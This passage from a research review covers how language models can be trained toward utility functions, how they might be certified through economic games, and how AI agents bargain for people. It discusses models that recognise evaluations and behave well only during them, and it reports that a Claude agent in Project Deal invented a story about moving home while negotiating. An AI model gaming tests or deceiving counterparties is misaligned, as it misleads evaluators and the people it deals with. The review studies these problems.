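Training worked much better than prompting in the prisoner's dilemma but carried over only partly to the other games. As trustee, the selfish version shared the money 55% of the time, although keeping it always paid more. It refused every offer of 15 points, even though refusing left it with only 10. It always proposed an equal split because it predicted that only 41% of responders would accept an unequal one, whereas 91% of people in Tilburg did.

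Transfer also depended on details of the training. In a version without cues about the model's identity, the selfish model shared as trustee only 9% of the time. The cues made a difference of 46 percentage points here, although Lu and colleagues describe their effect as limited.

They then estimated the weights again from the trained models' choices.

| Weight | Before training | Selfish target | After selfish training | Kantian target | After Kantian training |
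|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian concern | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The Kantian version came close to its target for Kantian concern but kept almost three quarters of GPT-4o's original guilt. The selfish version lost most of its guilt, which left it with about as much as the average Tilburg participant, but it moved away from its target by gaining some Kantian concern. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small, or that Kantian concern is hard to measure when a model predicts that others will behave as it does.

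### Cars, prices and safety tests

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on problems unlike the training games. In one, they asked the model to imagine riding with another passenger in a driverless car that must kill either its passengers or 20 pedestrians, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to buy a car that would save the most lives. The selfish version's average rating was 20 when the other passenger was a family member and 88 when it was a colleague. The Kantian version's averages were 66 and 67.

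Lu and colleagues attribute the first pair of answers to self-interest and the second to a universal rule. But a selfish passenger should want a car that protects its passengers whatever the harm to others, and the selfish version rated its interest in such a car at 0 and 1. The Kantian version's answers about the life-saving car were close to those of untrained GPT-4o, which gave 66 and 71. On most of the questions in the two car studies, the untrained model's answers were closer to people's than the Kantian version's were, although Chen and colleagues say that the Kantian version tracked people's moral judgments most closely.

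In the second test, two copies of a model sold competing products for 300 rounds. With a production cost of 1, the competitive price was 1.47 and the price that maximised joint profit was 1.93. The table shows average prices in the last 20 rounds of three runs.

| Emphasis of the prompt | Untrained GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
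| Undercutting to sell more | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

The Kantian version's utility function gives a seller a reason to charge more, because she considers what would happen if both sellers charged her price, and both earn the most when they charge 1.93. For a single round, k = 0.5 gives a price of about 1.71. The Kantian version nevertheless charged low prices, which Lu and colleagues interpret as a sign that its moral preference carried over. Low prices were good for customers, but customers don't appear in the function, so concern for them can't have come from the chosen preference.

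The most striking change was on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On a sample of 100 prompts, the safety score rose from 0.22 to 0.84, close to that of OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.88. Accuracy on a test of social bias also rose, from 0.72 to 0.97 on questions where the text contained the answer. Accuracy on factual questions hardly changed.

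Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement in jailbreak resistance to Kantian training, but Lu and colleagues report no separate results for the selfish version and no comparison with a model trained on equally careful answers about something else. Practice in working through problems step by step might have had the same effect. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) made a similar comparison with Gemma 2 27B and found that moral rewards made the model more resistant to hostile role instructions, while random rewards did not. However, the accuracy of the model trained with moral rewards fell by about 11 percentage points on an ethics test.

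### Certifying models by their choices

Chen and colleagues want to use such methods to regulate AI systems. An accredited evaluator would estimate a model's preferences from games, and the developer could then train the model towards a stated utility function. The evaluator would check the model's behaviour in simulations of its intended job and issue a certificate. A model that gives financial advice might have to pass trust games, while one that sets prices would face simulated competitors. Developers would not have to publish their code or training data.

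The certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and task, and it would expire if any of them changed. If a certified system later caused harm, courts would presume that the developer had not been negligent unless someone proved otherwise. In a stricter version, developers of high-impact systems would need insurance, and insurers could demand certification. Chen and colleagues compare the tests to bank stress tests, which check whether a bank would survive a crisis without examining every decision its managers make.

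The expiry rule fits the evidence well, because removing a few identity cues greatly changed the selfish model's behaviour. It is harder to establish whether the games predict behaviour in the job itself. Chen and colleagues agree that a profile is useful only if it predicts more than the games used to measure it. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the target functions did not predict refusals in the ultimatum game, and the Kantian function did not explain the low prices. An evaluator could still certify the pricing model based on the prices observed in the simulation, but the estimated weights would then add little.

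A developer might also build a system that recognises the tests and behaves well only during them. Chen and colleagues would vary the payoffs and descriptions so nobody could prepare for each one, and would look for models that play fairly whatever the payoffs. They would treat deliberate evasion like the devices carmakers have used to cheat emissions tests.

These safeguards would catch a model that had memorised fair answers, but they would miss one that applied the approved function only when it saw a list of payoffs, because it would respond correctly to every new set of numbers. Such a model could arise without any intent to cheat, since Lu and colleagues train the model with instructions to maximise expected utility "when quantifiable payoffs are provided". An evaluator would therefore also need tests that look like ordinary work and list no payoffs, such as a customer's email asking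 for a refund.

Somebody also has to choose the utility function. Chen and colleagues argue that explicit weights would let citizens and courts see and challenge what a developer had chosen. They do not claim that Kantian morality is correct, and they suggest that a public safety board could set different standards for different uses. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* also counts transparency as a strength of moral rewards that designers write in advance, but describes them as too simple and inflexible to adapt to changing needs.

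A board would have to decide whose payoffs the function includes and how much weight each gets. If a pricing system's function left out customers, a high price could look moral. For a personal assistant, the board would also decide how much of the principal's money the assistant may give up for others. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites research in which moral constraints encouraged cooperation but left models more open to exploitation by selfish players. Some people would accept that risk when selling a bicycle and others would not, so a single approved weight would suit only some users.

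## Can an assistant learn the social preferences of the people it serves?

A designer could have the assistant learn from each user how much she is willing to give up for other people, instead of giving every user the same approved weight. Some users will say how much, but most of the evidence is in their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for finding a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. As Rawat and Rust note, such a function can describe a person more compactly than a record of her actions, and engineers have used learned reward functions to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

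However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A reward function that gives every outcome zero can explain any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that simplicity can't even rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

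Stuart Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Researchers formalise this idea as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share one payoff function but only the person knows it. The person therefore has a reason to teach the machine, for example by choosing an action that reveals more about her wishes than the one she would have chosen alone.

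### Concern for others, or a liking for the act

Suppose Anna cooks for her flatmate Ben every Friday, and an assistant works out from her choices that doing so is worth 2 units to her. Ben gains 4 units from the meal. Let r be Anna's own enjoyment of cooking and λ her weight on Ben's gain. All the assistant knows is that

r + 4λ = 2

Anna may love cooking and not care about Ben (r = 2, λ = 0), or she may not enjoy cooking but care about Ben (r = 0, λ = 0.5). The difference matters when the assistant acts for her. If she is working late on a Friday, ordering Ben a takeaway is pointless in the first case and nearly as good as cooking in the second.

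Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two explanations by observing the same individuals in different company. If Anna moves in with Carl, who gains nothing from a cooked dinner, and cooking is still worth 2 to her, then λ is zero. If its value drops to nothing, λ is 0.5. Their general formula for a group of n is

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ / (n − 1)) · Σ rₖ

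where rᵢ is what agent i wants for itself and the sum covers the other members of the group. This is the weighted sum described earlier, with λ as the weight on the others' average reward.

The assistant can also learn what Ben and Carl want by observing their behaviour, so it does not need to know this in advance. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing a single group leaves each agent's own rewards ambiguous, even if the observer already knows every λ. The observer can recover every λ exactly if it sees each agent in two groups and the change of partners alters the consequences of that agent's actions enough. In the cooking example, an observer with the wrong λ for Anna could explain her behaviour with Ben by adjusting its estimate of how much she enjoys cooking, but the same adjustment would not explain her behaviour with Carl.

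Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef wanted to cook, another to deliver dishes, and the third to do both, and all three were either indifferent to their partners or mildly spiteful. The system learned from 1,000 demonstrations, either all from one pair or spread over the three possible pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced a chef with an AI partner that used the inferred rewards and a level of altruism they chose. Random guessing would produce an error of 1 in the table.

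| Error in | One pair observed | Three pairs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Each chef's altruism | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| Each chef's own rewards | 0.225 | 0.016 |
| How well the remaining chef did with the AI partner | 0.330 | 0.025 |

The system learned only from unhelpful chefs but could still produce a helpful partner, because it had inferred what each chef wanted. A rival method that observed one pair of chefs failed badly at this. When the researchers increased the intended altruism, the other chef did no better and sometimes did worse. An assistant with a high λ can therefore leave people worse off if it is wrong about what they want.

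The simulated chefs in these tests followed the formula that the system was trying to fit, but real people may not. The model assumes that everybody knows what the others want and cares equally about all partners. If Anna cooks for Ben and not for Carl because she likes Ben, the assistant would overestimate how much she cares about people in general.

Concern for others also changes with experience. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) had 300 adults in the United States play a similar cooking game. Players close to the onions could pass some to a partner who had a longer walk, though this lowered their own score. In the next round the players swapped sides, and half of them had a partner who helped them. When they returned to the easy side, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others hardly changed. A system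 that assumes a fixed λ would wrongly attribute this increase to an error or a new personality.

Oliveira and colleagues trained separate agents on the behaviour of participants who identified as White and as Latino, and each agent reproduced its group's typical level of sharing. In the first round, the groups averaged 0.14 and 0.24 onions per soup, and only in that round was the difference statistically significant. Even then, it was much smaller than the standard deviations within the groups, which were 0.21 and 0.28. An assistant that guessed a user's generosity from her ethnic group would often be wrong.

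### Rules behind the choices

An assistant that learns how someone divides one good may still misjudge how they would divide another. In simulations from 2023, an AI assistant inferred from ultimatum games whether simulated players were selfish, altruistic or something else, and matched their behaviour accurately. But it generalised poorly when dividing an unfamiliar good, such as grams of medicine. It also took longer to recognise altruistic players when they wrote impolitely.

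With real users, it would be unclear how an assistant should generalise from their choices. Many people who split money evenly would give medicine to whoever is sickest. An assistant needs some idea of the rule behind the even split to know when to divide things differently.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to learn such rules from 55 people who repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. Their model first transforms each fact about a patient, for example by ignoring it or by counting only whether it passes a threshold, and then adds up the results. One participant treated all patients with one or more dependants as roughly equivalent on that factor, and considered the years of life gained only when a patient had no dependants. A model with a fixed weight per dependant would misrepresent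 this participant's judgements, because it would count the difference between one child and four as larger than the difference between none and one.

The new model predicted 90% of choices in both of the studies that supplied the data. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each fact a fixed weight, predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer the more elaborate model. The new model's advantage is that a user can inspect the rule it infers and object to it. It is harder to establish that the rule is really the one she uses. The model recovered the rules that Cousins and colleagues had written for simulated decision-makers, but nobody knows a real participant's true rule, so the inferred rule can't be checked against it.

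### When people know that an AI is learning

All these methods assume that people behave normally while the assistant learns. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested that assumption with 213 people, who each responded to 24 ultimatum offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. About half of them knew that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and a picture of a webcam reminded them of this. They refused low offers ($3 or less) more often than the other participants did, but refused higher offers no more often. In another experiment, people did the same when only strangers would meet the AI, so they were not just trying to secure better offers for themselves.

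Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same shift across five experiments. When participants came back and learned that their answers would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI before still refused unfair offers more often. A developer therefore can't get data free of this shift just by announcing that the training is over.

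A small change in which offers a person refuses can greatly change the estimate of their envy. Under the envy-and-guilt formula, a responder who accepts $2 out of $10 but nothing lower has an envy parameter, α, of about 0.33. If she refuses anything below $3 while training an AI, the estimate rises to 0.75. An assistant that used the higher estimate to bargain for her would reject deals she would have accepted.

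The experiments may exaggerate the problem, because fairness cost participants very little. In the 2023 study, participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise, or less than a cent on average.

It is also unclear what the participants were trying to do. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, Kool suggests that they may not have been thinking about the future, and that the set-up may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. But if people were showing the AI how it ought to treat others, their answers are good data for an AI that makes offers but misleading data for one that responds to offers on their behalf. People may also teach an AI to behave badly on purpose. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught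 Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours.

### Several principals

People have a further reason to mislead an assistant when it serves several of them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a machine that watches several people, infers what each wants, and then maximises either the sum of their payoffs or the lowest payoff. Each person wants the machine to favour her, whereas a single principal would have the same goal as the machine.

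Suppose an assistant watches where four flatmates eat and then picks a restaurant for their weekly meal. One of them, Ben, values Thai food at 10, pizza at 7 and curry at 0. If he eats Thai food while the assistant is watching, it will choose curry, which two of the others like. If he pretends to prefer pizza, it will choose pizza. He loses 3 units of enjoyment each time he eats pizza instead of Thai food during the observation period, and later gains 7 each time the group eats pizza instead of curry. After ten observed meals he has lost 30, so pretending leaves him better off only if the assistant goes on to choose at least five group meals.

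Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, proved that unless a deterministic system has only two possible results or lets one person decide, somebody's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do. His theorem applies when people's demonstrations matter little compared with what the machine does later, and it means that someone may gain by misrepresenting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues weaken this incentive by having people live with the choices they demonstrate, so that a person who lies gets a worse result during the demonstrations. This works better for frequent decisions, such as where to eat, than for rare ones, such as who gets the large bedroom, which leave no time for ten honest demonstrations.

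### Counting concern twice

Even if everyone is honest, adding up utilities that already include concern for others gives some people more weight. Let vᵢ be what person i gets out of a decision for herself, and let aᵢⱼ be the weight she puts on what person j gets. Her utility is

Uᵢ = vᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where the sum covers everyone else. If the assistant adds up all the utilities, vⱼ appears once in person j's own utility and again in the utility of everyone who cares about her. Its total weight is therefore

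1 + the sum of everyone else's aᵢⱼ

Someone whose nine friends each give her a weight of 0.1 counts for 1.9 people. A newcomer nobody knows counts for one, and a person others resent counts for less than one.

Suppose an assistant has one concert ticket to give to Anna or Ben. Anna would get 10 units of enjoyment from it and Ben 8. Anna puts a weight of 0.5 on Ben's enjoyment. Ben puts no weight on Anna's, but he may envy her, in which case he loses 0.3 units for each unit by which her enjoyment exceeds his. The table shows the sum of their utilities.

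| What the assistant counts | Anna gets the ticket | Ben gets the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Own enjoyment only | 10 | 8 |
| Enjoyment and Anna's concern for Ben | 10 | 12 |
| Enjoyment and Ben's envy | 7 | 8 |
| All three | 7 | 12 |

Anna would enjoy the concert more than Ben would, and she would rather go herself, which gives her a utility of 10, compared with 4 if Ben goes. The assistant still sends Ben because Anna is fond of him. If Ben's envy were also counted, Anna would get the ticket only if it were worth more than 17 to her.

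The sum also rewards people for hiding their kindness. If Anna had told the assistant she didn't care about Ben, and Ben had reported no envy, she would have won the ticket by 10 to 8. Ben could win it by reporting envy. An assistant that worked this way would teach its users to be, or at least sound, less generous than they are.

Double counting makes no difference when everybody receives the same amount of concern. If Anna and Ben each put a weight of 0.5 on the other, both count for 1.5 and the ticket goes to Anna. Some economists would also deny that double counting is a mistake. Anna cares about Ben, so his evening out satisfies two people's preferences and hers satisfies one. This defence is consistent if the assistant's job is to satisfy as many preferences as possible, but it means Anna loses the ticket because she cares about Ben.

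### Leaving some preferences out

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding up utilities, argued in 1977 that the sum should exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He held that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. The political theorist Robert Goodin later called such filtering "laundering" preferences. Russell's machines would need a similar filter, since spiteful preferences are also human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Russell counts antisocial preferences among the unsolved difficulties of his approach. The problem extends beyond sadists. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that some people's social preferences favour more inequality.

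Even if the assistant removes Ben's envy, Anna does not get her ticket, because the assistant still counts her affection for him. It also may not be able to remove envy without removing something worth keeping. In the envy-and-guilt formula, the same α makes a responder resent a lucky colleague and refuse an insulting offer. A flatmate who complains that Anna always gets the large bedroom may be envious or may have noticed that the arrangement is unfair, and an assistant that sets α to zero would disregard the complaint in either case.

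A stricter remedy counts only what each person gets for herself. The economist Paul Milgrom defended it in 1993 as a way to avoid double counting. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Mori, 2026) instead derives it from a principle of sovereignty, which says that if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as she does. Suppose Anna wants to spend her savings on a motorbike and her flatmates strongly disapprove. If society counted their disapproval, it could rank the purchase below not buying the bike, even though the bike affects nobody else. Mori proves that, under certain assumptions, a society that always respects sovereignty must maximise a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities, so concern for others can affect only the weights.

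One of the principle's assumptions is that people do not care whether their own luck matches other people's. That leaves out anyone who feels both envy and guilt, and so would rather win or lose together with others. Such people were common in the population samples described earlier. The principle is also of little use when goods are scarce. With a single ticket, no choice changes what Anna gets without changing what Ben gets. An assistant that sees only how they rank the two results can't tell how much of each ranking is self-regarding, which is the same problem as with Anna's Friday dinners.

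The strict remedy can also overrule a wish that everyone shares. Suppose a mother can either take a weekend away worth 10 to her or pay for a school trip worth 8 to her son. She gives his enjoyment a weight of 1.5, so the trip is worth 12 to her. Both of them prefer the trip, but the strict remedy would choose the weekend because its self-regarding gain is larger, 10 against 8. A sensible assistant would avoid this by treating the money as hers and letting her give it away. That works for gifts, but not for joint decisions in which nobody owns the thing to be divided.

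Mori cites a result by Eden and Piacquadio that starts from the opposite premise, that a social ranking must improve whenever everyone's overall utility rises. They find that such a ranking depends almost entirely on people's preferences about others and largely ignores what they want for themselves. A designer therefore has to decide whether it is worse to override a unanimous wish or to give neighbours a say in someone's personal choices, such as owning a motorbike.

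Mori also proposes setting each person's weight to the geometric mean of the weights that everyone, including herself, gives her. Suppose Anna cares about Ben and Carl as much as about herself. Ben and Carl feel the same about Anna but give each other only an eighth of the weight they give themselves. Ben's weight is then the cube root of 1 × 1 × ⅛, which is one half. Carl's is the same, and Anna's is 1.

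Anna counts twice as much as either of the others, whereas adding up the three utilities would make her count about 1.4 times as much. The method therefore increases the advantage of being popular. Mori acknowledges that society would inherit people's prejudices and might give more weight to those with many friends or a large family, and suggests that this is a reason to have courts and constitutions. The rule can also reject a plan that all three support. If Anna loses 17 under a plan and the other two gain 16 each, Anna's utility rises by 15 and each of theirs by 1, but the weighted sum falls by 1.

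### Norms for the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align an assistant with the standards of its role rather than search for the right sum, which they think is a mistake. People similarly expect certain things of a good secretary or solicitor, whoever the client is. In their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what its principal wants, and does not carry her preferences from one setting to another without good reason. It leaves hard choices to her. It also respects other people, so it might try to calm an angry user who wants to hurt somebody, and it might refuse to help.

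Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train models to meet something like a standard, though they don't describe it that way. When companies pay people to compare a model's answers, they usually ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, not which one the rater would personally like. The ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, and adding them up as if they were preferences can go wrong. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, the majority will teach the model that it is harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people the harm affects, or in some cases letting the strongest objection decide.

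Another of their examples is a model that can write stories copied from copyrighted books. Most users might enjoy the model, so adding up their enjoyment favours it. Copyright holders could still reasonably object, and everybody might, on reflection, accept a rule that gave them a veto. A role-based standard avoids double counting because neither the veto nor the refusal to cause harm depends on how many people are fond of the person affected.

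Defenders of preferences can answer that somebody must still decide what a good assistant does, and people disagree about that too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the affected parties to negotiate the standards, with different ones for different systems, so that nobody has to add up everyone's values. But negotiation favours those with something to bargain with, and a newcomer with no friends may do as badly in a negotiation as in Mori's weighted sum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the social influences that shape preferences can be oppressive, and so can norms. And if developers teach the standards by asking people for judgments, those people will know that they are training an AI.

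An assistant's role also leaves many decisions open. If the assistant is selling a bicycle to a student, its role can forbid lying about the brakes but can't determine whether to let her have it for £10 less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn what each user wants, and they regard reward functions as adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one value against another. Applied to the bicycle, this means that the norm rules out the lie and the seller's own λ determines whether to give the discount, provided the assistant has estimated λ correctly and has not, for example, mistaken the seller's enjoyment of haggling for indifference to students.

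## What fairness do people want from an assistant that acts for them?

An assistant that sells a bicycle for one person has to deal with a buyer whose interests also count. Companies already use AI to bargain with people. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) mentions chatbots that negotiate prices and terms with Walmart's suppliers, and an agent that haggles on Xianyu, a Chinese market for second-hand goods. The buyer may also have an assistant, and then the two assistants settle the price.

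### What people find appropriate

Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people hold a language model to the same standards as the person it stands in for, using the appropriateness ratings described earlier. In September 2025, they had 1,153 people from a representative British sample rate divisions of £10 in a dictator game, made either by a person or by a model acting for one. A month later, 1,505 Americans rated refusals in an ultimatum game. The table shows how much the average rating, on the scale from −1 to 1, changed when a model replaced the person. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

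| Offer, out of 10 | A model makes the division | A person refuses a model's offer | A model refuses a person's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10\* | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| 2 | −0.17\* | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| 4 | −0.21\* | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| 5 | −0.20\* | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| 6 | −0.12\* | +0.12\* | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.06 | +0.15\* | +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.17\* | −0.01 |

Raters judged an even split the most appropriate choice for both a model and a person. But they rated eight of the 11 divisions lower when a model made them, including the even split, whose rating fell nearly as much as that of an offer of 4. An even split isn't stingy, so some of the disapproval seems to be about a machine making the decision at all. The drop was much smaller for divisions that gave the recipient more than half, so stinginess mattered too.

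Niszczota and Antoniou found no significant objection to a model refusing offers, though they had expected one because punishing unfairness seems to be a job for a person. Raters found it no more acceptable to refuse a low offer from a model than from a person, but they did find it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half when a model made it. The researchers suggest that people dislike a model being so generous at its principal's expense. Refusal would be an odd remedy for that, because refusing an offer of 8 out of 10 leaves the principal with nothing instead of 2. Raters may instead have suspected that the offer was a mistake.

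### Bargaining with a machine

People who bargain with an AI don't always behave as these ratings suggest. Niszczota and Antoniou cite a 2025 experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which people demanded more to accept an offer from a language model. According to Fu and colleagues, proposers in that experiment also offered less when a model decided for the responder. In a repeated ultimatum game run by Borthakur and colleagues, people refused poor offers from an AI more often than poor offers from a person, and refused generous ones less often, and neither difference matches the ratings. Unlike a player, who loses 8 units by refusing an offer of 8, a rater loses nothing by calling a refusal appropriate.

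Fu and colleagues studied a longer negotiation at the University of Osaka in March 2026, with 78 participants and the language model GPT-5.4. Two players had up to three turns to divide 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first could refuse that and make a final offer. Each refusal cut the value of a point to 60% of its previous value for the first player and to 40% for the second.

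If both players cared only about points, the first player would open by offering the second 16. On the last turn he could keep all 100 points, which would then be worth 36 to him. To avoid that, the second player would have to offer him 60 points on the middle turn, which would also be worth 36 to him. She would keep 40, worth 16 to her, so she should accept 16 at the start.

Some participants bargained with each other and others with GPT-5.4. In one version, the AI's points went to nobody. In another, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI had earned against somebody else. The experimenters explained this rule but left participants to work out that the points they gave the AI might be paid to another person.

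| | Against a person | Against an AI | Against an AI whose points might pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even opening offers by people, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below half that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered less to an AI, and the possibility that somebody might benefit did not raise their average offer. It did make them much more willing to accept a low offer. They refused 3 low offers when somebody might benefit and 18 in the other version. Self-interest can't explain this, because participants' own points counted only half the time when somebody might benefit, so they had less to lose by refusing. The evidence is weak, though, because each version had only 26 participants, and a few people who refused repeatedly could account for much of the difference.

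GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 games. It refused 41 opening offers from people, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have given it less than the offer it refused. On average it asked for about 41 points, worth less than 17 after the delay. When people refused offers from the AI whose points went to nobody, all 18 of their counteroffers would also have given them less than they had refused, perhaps because they were angry at the offer. Raters may accept that a model can refuse on somebody's behalf, but someone who lost money because their assistant did this might not.

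### When agents trade for people

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and machines bargain in a game with more room for mutual gain. They put 216 people in groups of three and gave each player ten chips of each colour, with two to four colours in a game. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Other chips were worth between 10 cents and $1, and players knew only their own values. Players took turns proposing swaps and earned any increase in the total value of their chips.

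Two language models from May 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then played the same games, as did programs called Bayesian agents. Each Bayesian agent tracks how much the other players might value their chips, rules out values that don't fit those players' answers, and proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself.

With three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents reached between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colours. People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other players often refused.

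Each group contained only one type of player, so GPT-4o did as well as people only in groups where everyone was equally accommodating. An assistant that bargained this way against a tougher opponent could lose most of the gain that should have gone to the person it acts for.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with the same kind of game. The 243 participants each played three games, with Gemini 2.5 Flash helping in a different role each time. As an advisor, it proposed a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on the player's own plan, and as a delegate, it acted without asking. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

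44% of participants said they would choose the advisor again, compared with 19% for the delegate and 15% for the coach. But groups did best with the delegate, achieving about 8 percentage points more of the possible gain than people without AI. The advisor and the coach made little difference. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing three kinds of help, and the people without AI came from an earlier experiment.

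Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to users editing the AI's proposals towards small, even swaps, which the researchers describe as a way of building trust. The edits only weakly support this explanation. Users changed 29% of the advisor's proposals, making the trade smaller in 49% of those edits and larger in 37%. They also had only a minute per turn, and the AI used about ten seconds of it, so some may have been cautious or rushed rather than concerned about fairness.

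The delegate does not seem to have exploited people who bargained for themselves. In games where it was available, players who never used it to make offers earned slightly more than those who did. But those players chose not to use it, and may already have been better bargainers.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, recruited 69 employees in December 2025 and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then traded without consulting the employees again.

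Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, and in the other two each employee had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The employees exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Among items that sold more than once across the four runs, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences were substantial. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

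Employees rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily have arisen by chance.

### What a fair rating can miss

A seller can judge a price fair because she doesn't know how much more the buyer would have paid. Suppose she would accept $30 for a bike and the buyer would pay $70. Any price in between leaves both better off. At $38 she gains $8 and he gains $32, while at $65 she gains $35 and he gains $5. If she applied the envy-and-guilt formula to these gains with an envy weight of 0.5, selling at $38 would be worth 8 − 0.5 × 24 = −4 to her, and she would refuse. But she never learns that he would have paid $70, so she knows only that she got $8 more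 than her minimum.

This difficulty doesn't arise in the dictator and ultimatum games, because both players know there is £10 to divide. In the chip game, players can't see the total gain, and they seem to have judged fairness by counting chips instead. Suppose Anna swaps a blue chip for one of Ben's green chips. A green chip is worth 50 cents to both of them, but a blue chip is worth 20 cents to Anna and 55 cents to Ben. The one-for-one swap looks even, but Anna gains 30 cents and Ben gains 5.

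Average ratings can also hide unfair deals. On a scale with 4 in the middle, a deal that strongly favours the buyer and one that equally favours the seller average 4, the same as two fair deals. Ratings of single deals leave out deals that were never made, and employees with Haiku made fewer deals.

However, a difference of two or three dollars is not necessarily unfair. People accept that some of their neighbours haggle better than others, and the employees were colleagues trading for fun with their employer's money. It matters more whether the same side keeps losing. Someone whose agent did slightly worse in every purchase could lose a lot over a year, even if no single deal was bad enough to complain about. She would notice only if she could compare her prices with other people's.

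### Developers' rules for the other side

Developers have begun to write down how their models should treat people the models don't work for. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users of those products. The other party to a negotiation is not a principal, and Claude should be honest and considerate towards them, but "without representing their interests in the negotiation".

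Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the document, want Claude to give weight to third parties' interests even though it doesn't take instructions from them. They also ask for more honesty than people usually expect of each other. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including with white lies, though it may keep its opinions to itself. A Claude agent selling a bicycle could presumably withhold its principal's lowest price, but it could not invent a rival buyer.

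It is less clear what being considerate requires. If the brakes are worn, the general aim of avoiding harm gives Claude a strong reason to warn the buyer. It is harder to say whether Claude should mention a scratch that the photographs don't show, or tell a buyer who offers £150 that the bicycle usually sells for £90. Claude could let her overpay without saying anything false.

The other party's status also depends on where the conversation takes place. Someone who haggles with a shop's assistant on the shop's website is normally a user, and therefore a principal with some protections that the shop cannot remove. If she bargains with a private seller's assistant, she is a third party. Anthropic asks Claude to be courteous to the other side's AI agent as long as the agent is courteous too, and allows Claude to be suspicious of an agent that acts in bad faith. This resembles reciprocity, but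 it applies to Claude's courtesy and trust rather than to the price.

Agents may not follow such rules. In Project Deal, which took place shortly before Anthropic published the constitution, one agent arranged for its principal to spend a day with a colleague's dog. In the process, it made up a story about moving into a new home, although nobody lost money. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online.

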